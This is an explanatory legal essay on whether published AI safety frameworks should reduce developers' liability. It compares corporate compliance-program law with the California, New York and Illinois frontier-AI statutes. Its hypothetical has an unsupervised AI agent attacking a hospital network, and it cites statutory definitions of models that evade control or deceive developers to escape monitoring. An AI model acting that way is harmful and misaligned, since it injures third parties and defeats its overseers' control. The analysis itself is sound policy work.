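# Should documented oversight programs reduce AI developers' liability for harms?

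## The question and the legal terms it uses

Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying money. In parts of US corporate law, a company that broke the rules owes less if it had a credible compliance program at the time. Such a program uses internal rules, training, monitoring, reporting channels and discipline to prevent and detect violations. The federal sentencing guidelines, for example, let a judge set a lower fine for a convicted company that had one. The largest AI developers publish something comparable called a safety framework, a written account of how the company tests its models for severe risks, what safeguards it applies and who decides on release. Lawyers and legislators disagree about whether a safety framework should earn a developer similar leniency.

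In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes such a framework, committing to test every new model for skill at cyberattacks and to add safeguards before releasing any model that scores above a set threshold. It then releases a model. Eight months later, a customer leaves the model running unsupervised as an agent on a long task, and the model breaks into a hospital chain's network and destroys data and equipment worth $2 billion. The hospitals had no dealings with the developer. How should the framework affect what the developer owes?

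The published document does not show whether the developer followed it, which is the most important fact, because the same document would be on the company's website on release day either way. The developer's staff may have run every test, and the safeguards failed even though most experts had thought them adequate. Or the staff may have skipped the tests to meet a launch date, in which case the framework was a paper program, one that exists in documents but does little to change what the company does.

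### What the developer might owe

A penalty is a payment or other sanction that the state imposes to punish and deter. Compensatory damages go to the injured to cover their losses, here up to $2 billion for the hospitals. Courts award punitive damages to the plaintiff in addition to compensation, but only for especially bad conduct, such as knowingly ignoring a danger.

Which of these a legislature proposes to reduce matters a great deal, because it determines who pays for the developer's incentive. If the state forgives part of a penalty in return for a good program, it gives up its own money, but if it forgives compensatory damages, the hospitals bear the loss. An argument strong enough to justify a smaller penalty may therefore be much too weak to justify reducing compensatory damages.

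Whether the developer owes compensatory damages depends on the rule a court applies. The ordinary rule for accidents is negligence, which requires the hospitals to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. They must usually show that each point is more likely true than not. Even without a special statute, the framework matters because it helps to show what the developer knew and did.

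Under strict liability, a developer must pay for harm it caused even if it was careful. US courts apply this rule to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, and scholars disagree about whether it should extend to advanced AI. Where strict liability applies, proof of careful testing is not a defense unless a statute makes it one.

Product liability, the body of law on defective goods, combines strict liability and negligence. A manufacturer is strictly liable for an item that left the factory flawed. For a bad design or a missing warning, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm, which comes close to asking whether the manufacturer was careful. Courts have not settled how far AI models count as products.

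Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both favor existing liability law over new safety rules. Eastland also found few precedents on how careful a developer has to be, or on how to divide the blame between the developer and the customer who deployed the model. Proposals for leniency would therefore reduce a liability whose extent no court has yet determined.

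### From evidence to immunity

Liability credit is any legal rule that lowers what a company owes, or the chance that it owes anything, because of its oversight program. The strength of the credit depends heavily on who has to prove what.

The weakest legal effect the program can have is to serve as evidence of care. The hospitals must still prove that the developer was careless. The developer shows the jury its test records, and the jury gives them whatever weight it sees fit. The hospitals can also use the framework as evidence if the developer broke its own commitments.

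A penalty reduction lowers what the company owes the state by a definite amount, but it does not affect the hospitals' claim. The state must first prove the violation. The company must then persuade the judge or the agency that its program generally worked, even though it failed to prevent this violation.

A rebuttable presumption applies to the hospitals' claim. If the developer proves some basic facts, such as having a framework and following it, the court accepts that it took reasonable care unless the hospitals disprove it. How much this helps the developer depends on the statute's wording. Plaintiffs in a negligence case already have to prove carelessness, so a presumption that ordinary evidence can overturn changes little. If the statute requires "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard, many plaintiffs who would otherwise have won will lose.

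An affirmative defense puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it can protect the developer more than a presumption does. Once the developer proves that it met the conditions in the statute, the hospitals lose, or recover less, even if they can show that the developer was careless.

Full immunity bars the claim unless the hospitals prove that an exception applies, typically that the developer acted recklessly or intentionally. The developer need only show that it belongs to the protected class. Illinois SB 3444 would move developers toward full immunity. It is a separate bill from SB 315, which became law in Illinois.

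Legislators often use the term "safe harbor" for a rule that protects a company from liability if the company meets stated conditions. The term can cover a presumption, a defense or an immunity, so readers can't tell much from it about how strong the protection is.

### What a framework contains, and who must have one

Most safety frameworks rest on conditional commitments. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, tests each model against that threshold, and lists the safeguards it will put in place before releasing a model that crosses it. The large developers began doing this voluntarily, and three states have since made it a legal duty.

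California acted first, enacting SB 53 in September 2025. The legal archive AGORA reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

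The three laws cover the same companies. A "frontier developer" is one that trains a broad, general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework.

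The contents are nearly identical too. The developer must describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it applies, and how it reviews those assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. It must explain how it uses outside assessors and recognized standards, how it protects its model weights (the numbers set by training, which a thief would need to copy the model), and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover internal governance, how it updates the framework, and the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

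All of this concerns "catastrophic risk", which the three laws define narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The attack on the hospitals meets this definition, but an otherwise identical attack that caused $900 million in damage and injured nobody would not. A developer sued over a chatbot's bad medical advice would be citing a framework written to address different risks.

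The laws differ mainly in their timing, their reporting deadlines and their use of auditors.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 (the act itself takes effect a year earlier) |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |
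| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and death or injury after someone steals the model weights or the developer loses control of the model. It also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and the danger of catastrophe materially increases, even if nobody is hurt. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours.

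Only the state attorney general can sue for the fines in the table. Grounds include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework. New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

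The audits are Illinois's main innovation, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) ranks them first among the differences from the other two states. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor has access to unredacted material and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and disclosure duties, rather than on whether the safeguards are effective.

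The fines are tiny compared with the loss in the example: $1 million is 0.05% of $2 billion. If a court halved that fine because the developer had a good program, the developer would save $500,000. Prosecutors and other agencies may be able to seek larger penalties under other laws, but the penalties under these three acts are too small for a reduction to matter much. The damages are far larger, and they are owed to the hospitals.

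The three acts leave the law on damages unchanged. Each provides that its duties add to those under other law and do not limit existing rights or remedies, so a developer that complies fully with all three gets no statutory protection against the hospitals' claim. The hospitals get no new claim either. New York and Illinois expressly decline to create a private right to sue over violations, so the hospitals must rely on negligence and the other ordinary rules. New York also preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, and in the example the developer would surely point to the customer who left the model unattended.

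### Why reward what the law already requires?

These laws complicate the case for liability credit, which makes most sense as a reward for voluntary measures. A large developer in California that writes, publishes and follows a framework has done what the law requires. Drivers must likewise hold a license, and holding one does not reduce their liability for the damage they cause.

Supporters of credit can answer that the statutes require a framework but don't require it to be good. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". The draft changed considerably afterward, but the enacted law still requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and New York's version requires the description "in detail" without setting a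 minimum level of safety. A developer could satisfy all three states by describing weak safeguards honestly and applying them faithfully. Credit could reward developers that go beyond that.

An early text from the New York State Senate barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required annual independent audits. Complying with that ban would have been close to taking reasonable care, so reducing a compliant developer's liability would have excused little negligence. The final RAISE Act contains neither the ban nor the audits, and its fines are lower. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that the amendment cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

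The puzzle can therefore be solved only if developers get credit for doing more than compliance requires, and if somebody can measure the difference. Credit for compliance alone could even do harm. A developer that risks a fine for breaking its own framework already has a reason to promise little in it, and reducing its damages for following the framework would give it another. The Illinois audits do not remove the difficulty, because outside checking will itself be a legal duty there from 2028. These state duties may also change, since a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

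### Four positions and the facts that divide them

Some people would protect a developer from liability if it documents its safety work and does what it has documented, because they think companies will do more of this work if they are rewarded for it. Others would give that protection only if an independent verifier, an outside body that the developer does not control, has checked the oversight program. More skeptical people would let courts consider the program only as evidence. Those with the strictest position would make the developer pay in full for the harm its model causes, whatever program it had.

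Values account for part of this disagreement, especially over whether the hospitals should ever bear a loss for the sake of better incentives. Much of the rest turns on four questions of fact:

- Does the prospect of credit make a company more careful, or does it mostly produce paperwork?
- Do compliance programs reduce wrongdoing?
- Can courts and regulators tell a working program from a paper one?
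- Do AI developers follow their own safety frameworks?

The case for protecting documented programs depends on favorable answers to all four questions. If courts are poor at spotting paper programs, the case for outside verification may still hold, provided the verifiers are better at it. The evidence-only position also depends on how well courts can spot them, because a jury that cannot recognize a paper program will give it too much weight. Full liability depends least on the answers, at least where strict liability applies, because the court then never has to judge the program.

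## How the law rewards corporate compliance programs

Compliance credit matters in US federal law because a company can be guilty of a crime that it told its employees not to commit. Under the usual test, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a company is guilty if an employee or other agent commits the offense within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, even if the company expressly forbade it.

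Lawyers call this rule respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". Courts first developed it for civil claims. A delivery firm must pay when its on-duty driver carelessly hits a pedestrian, however well it trained the driver. In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), a case about illegal rebates on sugar shipments, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could apply the same idea to crimes.

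*United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972) shows that a company can be convicted for an employee's crime even if its managers told him not to commit it. Hotels and other businesses in Portland, Oregon, formed an association to attract conventions and asked hotel suppliers to contribute 1% of their sales to member hotels. The hotels agreed to favor suppliers that paid and to buy less from those that did not, which was an illegal boycott under federal antitrust law. One hotel's manager and his assistant testified that they had twice told the purchasing agent not to take part. The agent admitted threatening a supplier anyway because he was angry with its representative. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of the company that ran the hotel.

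The Ninth Circuit reasoned that owners press their managers for profit, so employees are unlikely to take a general instruction to obey antitrust law seriously. If they ignore it, the company keeps the gains. Holding the company criminally liable would push its owners to control their staff as well as they could. The court also objected that the company had issued instructions "without undertaking to enforce those instructions by means commensurate with the obvious risks".

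That remark seemed to leave room for a defense by companies that did enforce their rules. *Defense Groups Lose Bid to Challenge Vicarious Corporate Criminal Liability* (Coyle, 2009) reports a less favorable ruling from another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit. The defendant managed a fleet of tankers, and its crew had falsified records to hide the dumping of waste oil at sea. Business groups and defense lawyers urged the court to make prosecutors prove that a company lacked effective policies against the crime. The court refused, though it held that a compliance program might help to show that an employee had acted outside the scope of the job.

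Luskin (2020), in *Caring About Corporate Due Care*, argues that the rule's use in criminal law has gone beyond the reasons that justify it. Many states have a narrower rule, under which a junior employee's misconduct is not always enough to convict the company. In federal cases, though, a compliance program rarely prevents a conviction once prosecutors have proved the employee's crime. It helps mainly when prosecutors decide whether to charge the company and when a judge sets the fine.

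### How a judge calculates the fine

Chapter Eight of the federal sentencing guidelines has governed the sentencing of organizations since 1991. A judge must calculate the recommended fine range but may impose a fine outside it, because the guidelines are advisory.

A compliance program doesn't reduce the restitution a company owes. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), the judge orders the company to repay an identifiable victim's full loss, with exceptions for some cases in which there are too many victims or the losses are too complicated to calculate. If the company can't afford both restitution and a fine, the judge must lower the fine.

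For most companies, the judge then works out the fine in four steps. (A company that existed mainly to commit crimes gets no such calculation, because the fine is meant to take everything it owns.)

1. The judge finds the base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table that ranks offenses by seriousness, the company's gain from the crime, and the loss that it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
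2. The judge gives the company a culpability score, which measures how much blame it deserves.
3. The score determines a minimum and a maximum multiplier. Multiplying the base fine by each gives the recommended range.
4. The judge picks a figure within the range, then adds any gain from the crime that the company has not given up through restitution or other repairs.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the amounts in the base-fine table to account for inflation. For offenses committed since November 1, 2026, base fines in the table range from $10,000 to $200 million. The previous range was $8,500 to $150 million.

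Every company starts with a culpability score of 5. The judge then adjusts it as follows.

| Factor | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Managers took part in the offense, condoned it or deliberately ignored it | +1 to +5, depending on their seniority and the company's size |
| Similar misconduct within the past ten years | +1 or +2 |
| The offense broke a court order or a condition of probation | +1 or +2 |
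| The company obstructed the investigation | +3 |
| The company had an effective compliance program at the time | −3 |
| The company accepted responsibility | −1 |
| It accepted responsibility and fully cooperated | −2 in total |
| It did both and had promptly reported the offense itself, before an investigation was imminent | −5 in total |

### What three points are worth

Suppose the base fine is $10 million and nothing in the company's record raises or lowers its score. At 5 points, the multipliers are 1.00 and 2.00, so the fine range is $10 million to $20 million. An effective program lowers the score to 2, where the multipliers are 0.40 and 0.80. The range is then $4 million to $8 million, 60% lower at both ends.

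The same three points are worth different amounts to different companies.

| Culpability score | Multipliers | Range on a $10 million base fine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 2.00 to 4.00 | $20 million to $40 million |
| 8 | 1.60 to 3.20 | $16 million to $32 million |
| 7 | 1.40 to 2.80 | $14 million to $28 million |
| 5 | 1.00 to 2.00 | $10 million to $20 million |
| 3 | 0.60 to 1.20 | $6 million to $12 million |
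| 2 | 0.40 to 0.80 | $4 million to $8 million |
| 0 or less | 0.05 to 0.20 | $500,000 to $2 million |

A company that goes from 10 points to 7 saves 30%, while one that goes from 3 to 0 saves more than 80% at the top of the fine range and more than 90% at the bottom. The discount is therefore proportionally largest for the least blameworthy companies, although the minimum fine falls by about $6 million in nearly every case because each point is usually worth the same amount.

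The discount can also fail to lower the fine range. A company that starts with a score of 5 and earns the full reduction for reporting its own crime is at 0. A good program would take it to −3, but the multipliers stop falling at 0. The judge may consider the negative score when choosing a fine within the range, which is a much weaker benefit.

The formula is also limited to certain crimes, including fraud, bribery, price-fixing, money laundering and tax crimes. It sets a floor under the multipliers for price-fixing. Judges set fines for environmental crimes under general sentencing law instead. In fiscal 2025, judges applied the formula in 36 of the 110 organizational cases in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's data. Only 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced over thirty years received the program discount, according to *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022).

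### What counts as an effective program

A company can't earn the three points with a policy manual alone. Section 8B2.1 of the guidelines requires it to use due diligence to prevent and detect crime, and to promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct and obedience to the law. At a minimum, it must do all of the following:

- set standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime;
- have a board that understands and oversees the program, a senior executive with overall responsibility for it, and someone to run it day to day who has adequate resources, authority and direct access to the board;
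- make reasonable efforts to keep people with a record of illegal activity out of positions of substantial authority;
- train everyone from directors to ordinary employees, and outside agents where appropriate;
- monitor and audit its operations, evaluate the program periodically, and give staff a way to report suspicions without fear of retaliation;
- reward people for following the program and discipline those who break the law or fail to take reasonable steps to stop others;
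- respond to any crime it finds and fix the program where necessary.

The company must also periodically assess which crimes are likely in its business and adjust the program to match. If its salespeople can set prices, for example, it needs procedures against price-fixing. A small company can do all this less formally, for instance by having managers monitor staff as they walk around.

A judge considers a compliance program only after it has failed at least once. The guideline therefore requires a program to be "generally effective", and one undetected crime doesn't prove that it wasn't. Repeated misconduct of a similar kind raises doubts, as does a failure to follow normal industry practice or the standards in government regulations.

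Nothing in the guideline denies credit to a program because the law requires it. Chapter Eight used to let a judge raise the fine to cancel some or all of the discount if a court or agency had ordered a particular company to adopt its program. That provision partly addressed whether an AI developer should earn credit for a framework that state law already requires. The Commission deleted it in November 2025 as part of a wider effort to simplify sentencing, so it probably wasn't taking a position on that question.

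### How a company loses the credit

A company with an effective program can still lose the three points if it learns of the offense and then unreasonably delays reporting it to the authorities. The guidelines allow it a reasonable time to investigate first, and it need not report anything if it reasonably concludes that no offense occurred.

The company also generally loses them if senior people were involved. This rule covers directors, executive officers, the heads of major business units and the people responsible for the compliance program. Condoning the crime counts as involvement, and so does being "willfully ignorant" of it, which means failing to investigate despite knowing enough that a reasonable person would have. If the person involved had substantial authority but ranked lower, such as a plant manager, the judge presumes that the program was ineffective, and the company may try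 to prove otherwise. The same presumption applies to senior people in companies with fewer than 200 employees.

A company can escape the bar and the presumption if it meets four conditions:

- The people who run the program report directly to the board or one of its committees.
- The program detected the offense before outsiders did, or were reasonably likely to.
- The company promptly reported the offense to the authorities.
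- Nobody who runs the program took part in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it.

Suppose the developer in the hospital example told its customers that it had run safety tests it had actually skipped to meet a launch date, and a jury convicted it of fraud. Under these rules, if the chief executive knew, the developer would get no discount for its framework, however thorough the document was. It could recover the discount only if its own program had caught the lie early and the company had promptly reported it. A compliance officer who could go straight to the board would therefore help the developer a great deal, as would a safe channel for engineers to report skipped tests.

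### A complete defense in Britain and Italy

Under British bribery law, a company's compliance program can determine whether the company is guilty at all. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offense if someone associated with it, such as an employee or agent, pays a bribe to win business or another advantage for it. The company has a complete defense if it proves it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent such bribery. It must prove this on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely true than not.

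Some people worried about the word "adequate", because procedures that failed to stop a bribe were arguably not adequate. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2019 that courts should read it no more strictly than "reasonable in all the circumstances". Parliament used similar wording when it created a comparable offense for fraud.

Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* created the fraud offense, which took effect on September 1, 2025. It applies to large organizations, broadly those that meet at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets. An organization is guilty if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud to benefit it or, in some cases, its clients. Prosecutors don't have to show that managers ordered or knew about the fraud, according to the Home Office's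 *Offence of failure to prevent fraud introduced by ECCTA*. The fine is unlimited, as Birketts' *New Failure to Prevent Fraud* notes.

To escape conviction for failure to prevent fraud, an organization must prove that it had the fraud prevention procedures that could reasonably be expected of it or, as Miller (2025) points out in *Failure to Prevent Fraud*, that it was reasonable to have none. The Home Office's *Guidance to organisations on the offence of failure to prevent fraud* describes good procedures, but it is only advisory.

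A British company with a good enough program is therefore acquitted, whereas an American company with a good program is still guilty but pays a smaller fine. A British company whose procedures fall just short, however, has no statutory right to a fixed discount like the one in Chapter Eight. The defense also doesn't apply under a separate section of the 2023 act, which makes a company guilty of economic crimes that its senior managers commit within the scope of their authority. In both countries, then, a program helps far less when the wrongdoer is senior.

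Italy gets closer to a detailed code for what a program must contain. Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 makes companies answer in criminal court for certain crimes that people commit in the company's interest or to its advantage, although the decree calls this liability "administrative". If the offender held a senior position, the company escapes liability by proving four things:

- Management had adopted and effectively implemented a program suited to preventing that kind of crime, before the crime occurred.
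- An internal body with independent powers supervised the program and kept it up to date.
- The offender got around the program by fraud.
- The supervisory body did its job properly.

It is hard to prove, as the company must, that the offender fraudulently evaded the program. If a senior manager could commit the crime just by ignoring the rules, the company will struggle to show that anyone evaded them. For crimes by junior staff, the company is liable only if poor direction or supervision made the crime possible. If it had effectively implemented a suitable program before the crime, it is not liable.

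Two other parts of the Italian decree are relevant to AI. A company that avoids liability for a senior manager's crime must still give up the profit it made from that crime. A company without a good program can reduce its fine after the crime. The fine falls by between a third and a half if, before the trial opens, the company either fully compensates the victims and repairs the damage or puts a suitable program in place. It falls by between half and two-thirds if the company does both. The lower fine gives companies a reason to compensate victims sooner.

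### When victims sue their employer

The rules described so far concern what a company owes the state. In one area of US employment law, a company can also use its compliance program to defeat a victim's claim for compensation.

In June 1998, the Supreme Court held in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* that employers are normally liable under federal civil rights law for sexual harassment by supervisors. If the supervisor took a job action against the victim, such as firing or demoting her, the employer has no defense based on its program. Otherwise, the employer can avoid liability by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure or otherwise avoid the harm.

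The city's policy against sexual harassment in *Faragher* is a good example of a paper program. The city had never distributed it to the lifeguards at the beach where two supervisors were harassing Beth Ann Faragher. The policy also gave no assurance that staff could complain to anyone other than their supervisors. The Court held that the city had not taken reasonable care and could not use the defense.

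The justices said the civil rights statute aimed mainly to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. That makes the defense the best precedent here for people who want to reduce AI developers' liability to victims. Legislators could say they are making the same trade, giving up some compensation to prevent more harm.

The requirement about the employee's own conduct limits that precedent. It applies an old principle of damages law that people can't recover for losses they could reasonably have avoided. An employee who knew about a fair complaint procedure and never used it may have missed a chance to stop the harassment. The hospitals had no such chance, because nobody gave them a way to object to how a stranger was using the developer's model. A customer who ignored warnings to supervise the model and then suffered damage to its own systems would be more like the employee, but ordinary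 negligence law can already reduce that customer's damages for carelessness.

A year later, the Court dealt with punitive damages in *Kolstad v. American Dental Association*. Carole Kolstad sued her employer for sex discrimination after it promoted a man instead of her. A plaintiff can win punitive damages for job discrimination only by proving that the employer acted with malice or "reckless indifference" to federally protected rights. The Court held that an employer doesn't owe punitive damages for a manager's discriminatory decision if the decision went against the employer's good-faith efforts to obey the law. The employer still owes compensation for the discrimination.

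The reason for this limit applies directly to AI. A company that knows what a law requires is more likely to look recklessly indifferent to it. The Court worried that without some protection, an employer that educated its managers about discrimination would expose itself to punitive damages. An AI developer that searches hard for dangerous abilities has a similar problem, since its test records may later help a plaintiff prove that it knew of the danger, while a developer that never looked has no such records. Protecting good-faith testing from punitive damages would make developers less tempted to avoid it, and the hospitals could still recover their full loss.

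In the tanker case, business groups cited the harassment decisions to argue that criminal courts should give companies similar credit for their policies. According to Coyle, the Second Circuit replied that its own precedents settled the matter, whatever the Supreme Court had decided in other areas of law. The result is rather odd, because a good policy can defeat an employee's civil claim but can't by itself defeat a federal prosecution.

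### What each rule reduces

Sorting these rules by who loses money makes the pattern clear.

| Rule | What a good program reduces | Does the victim receive less? |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter Eight, US | The criminal fine | No. The judge orders restitution separately |
| "Adequate" and "reasonable" procedures, UK | The company is not guilty and pays no fine | Not directly. The victim can still sue |
| Decree 231, Italy | The company avoids the sanction, but not the loss of its profit | Not directly. The victim can still sue |
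| *Kolstad*, US | Punitive damages | Yes, but only what exceeds the loss |
| *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, US | The whole claim, including compensatory damages | Yes, if the victim unreasonably failed to complain or avoid the harm |

Of the rewards described so far, only the harassment defense takes away compensation for an actual loss. Some states' cybersecurity laws also do this, by giving companies with recognized security programs a defense to certain lawsuits over data breaches. These are exceptions to the general civil rule, under which the delivery firm must compensate the pedestrian even if its driver-training program was excellent.

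This seriously weakens the simplest argument for protecting AI developers, which is that the law already rewards good compliance programs and should treat safety frameworks the same way. Doing so would mostly reduce penalties, which are tiny under the state AI laws, and would not reduce the hospitals' claim. Reducing that claim would require a separate argument for making the hospitals bear part of the loss.

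### How well the analogy fits AI

The comparison also depends on what problem the credit corrects. Federal criminal law can convict a company that did everything reasonable to stop its employee, and the discount in Chapter Eight makes the punishment fit the company's blame. Negligence law needs much less correction, because the hospitals' claim should fail anyway if the AI developer took reasonable care. Additional credit would matter mainly when the developer had been careless or when a jury wrongly thought so. Supporters of credit can fairly point to the second possibility, because juries make mistakes and a lawsuit is expensive even for a defendant who wins.

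Strict liability is a closer match, since even a careful developer would have to pay. But strict liability is meant to make whoever runs a dangerous activity cover its costs, including those of accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Reducing damages for careful developers would defeat much of that purpose.

Another mismatch is that compliance programs are built to control people, who can understand a rule and fear dismissal, but the harm may come from an AI model. Chapter Eight defines an agent as an individual who is authorized to act for the organization, and an AI model is not an individual in the ordinary legal sense. A model's attack on the hospitals would therefore not make the developer guilty the way a purchasing agent's threat made the hotel company guilty. Prosecutors would have to find a crime by a person at the company, such as a false statement about testing.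 The people who approve the release of a major model also tend to be senior, and a company usually loses its credit when senior people are involved in the crime.

The most important difference is that a bribery program enforces a rule that already exists, while AI safety staff are often still trying to find out what the danger is. Compliance staff know what a bribe is, have decades of cases to learn from, and can check payments against invoices. AI safety staff have to decide which abilities would be dangerous, design tests for them, and guess how much safety margin to leave. The developer in the example could run every cyberattack test exactly as its framework required and have a perfect compliance record without making the model any safer, because the tests could miss an ability that appears only when the model works unsupervised for hours.

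The requirement that a program be "generally effective" is hard to apply to AI developers. A bank can compare its fraud losses from year to year, but catastrophes caused by AI are rare enough that a developer with poor safeguards could go years without one. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a program works. Judges could consider industry practice, as Chapter Eight requires, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. Comparing one developer with the others would show whether it was typical but not whether it was safe.

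Parts of the compliance model carry over to AI. Without knowing in advance which danger will matter most, a developer can give its safety chief direct access to the board, protect engineers who report problems, discipline managers who skip tests, and revise its framework after an incident. The state AI laws also contain some familiar kinds of rules. An auditor can check whether a developer reported an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline and whether it ran the tests it promised. If one employee hides an incident from a company that had trained its staff to report them, a smaller fine for the company makes as much sense as it does for bribery. But a compliance record can't show whether the promised tests were good enough to protect the hospitals, which is an engineering question.

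## The case for protecting developers that document their safety work

The discounts described so far mostly reduce what a company owes the state, so they can't by themselves justify a law that would defeat the hospitals' claim. Supporters of such a law want it to make liability more predictable and hold developers to one standard instead of many. They also want it to encourage developers to disclose what they know, and to let them write frankly about risk without giving future plaintiffs evidence.

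A developer releasing a model today can't know what a jury will consider reasonable care several years from now. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill known as the RISE Act (unrelated to New York's RAISE Act), includes a finding that unclear liability for AI errors holds back useful tools in professional work. If a statute lists what a developer must do, the developer can do it, and its insurers and investors can estimate the remaining risk.

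OpenAI has repeatedly argued for a single standard. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), proposed in a letter to California's governor that international and federal frameworks count toward compliance with state law (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The next year, his colleague Caitlin Niedermeyer warned Illinois legislators about a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

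The public would get disclosure in return for protecting developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis, the RISE Act's sponsor, argued in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that doctors, lawyers and engineers need to know what an AI tool can and can't do before they rely on it. Developers would publish that information because they would get no protection otherwise.

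The worry that liability could discourage frankness is much like the Supreme Court's worry in *Kolstad*. Suppose an engineer notices before release that the model behaves differently when it works alone for hours, and writes a memo about it. The memo might lead the company to fix the problem, but if the fix failed, the memo would also be the hospitals' best evidence against the company.

These are reasonable aims, but a legislature can pursue some of them without reducing anyone's damages. California, New York and Illinois already let a developer comply by meeting a designated equivalent standard. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois version a "safe-harbor provision." This kind of safe harbor spares a developer duplicate paperwork without affecting the hospitals' claim. Illinois legislators also considered a bill that would have gone much further.

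### What Illinois SB 3444 would protect

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) in the General Assembly on February 4, 2026. The bill would protect a developer from liability for a "critical harm" if the developer had met certain conditions on documenting its safety work and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

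A critical harm must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or do at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. The model must also have caused or "materially enabled" the harm, either through someone's creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by doing something without meaningful human intervention that would have been a crime if a person had done it.

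Under this definition, victims could recover less from a more damaging attack. If the attack on the hospitals had caused $900 million in damage, the bill would not apply, and a careless developer would owe the full amount. At $2 billion, the same developer could owe nothing. Supporters could reply that only the largest losses threaten to bankrupt a developer, which is a fair reason to limit liability for those losses. US nuclear law also limits liability, but it requires the industry to pay into insurance pools, which paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, according to PPC Land (2026). SB 3444 has no pool and doesn't require the developer to pay even the first $1 billion.

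The customer's negligence could also help the developer. If the customer had been watching the agent and approving each step, the attack might not count as a critical harm, and ordinary liability law would apply instead.

The bill covers any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, counts as a developer. Unlike the three state framework laws, the bill has no revenue test, so a well-funded startup with no sales could qualify.

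### Whether the developer has to follow its protocol

Under the bill, the developer must have published a "safety and security protocol" on its website and "adhered to" it before releasing the model. At release, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and the steps it took in response. These requirements are stricter than those described in the bill's official synopsis and some news reports, which mention only publication.

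The protocol covers much the same topics as the safety frameworks that state law now requires, but it needs only a "high-level summary" of each. The developer must give examples of what it "may" do if a model crosses each danger threshold. It must disclose whether it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to use any. It may redact trade secrets and other proprietary information. A developer could meet these requirements with a vague protocol that commits it to little and is easy to follow.

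The developer also has to follow the protocol only "prior to the release", and the attack on the hospitals came eight months later. If the developer had promised to watch for dangerous use and then dismissed its monitoring team the day after launch, it would still have met this condition. The hospitals would have to show that abandoning the monitoring was reckless.

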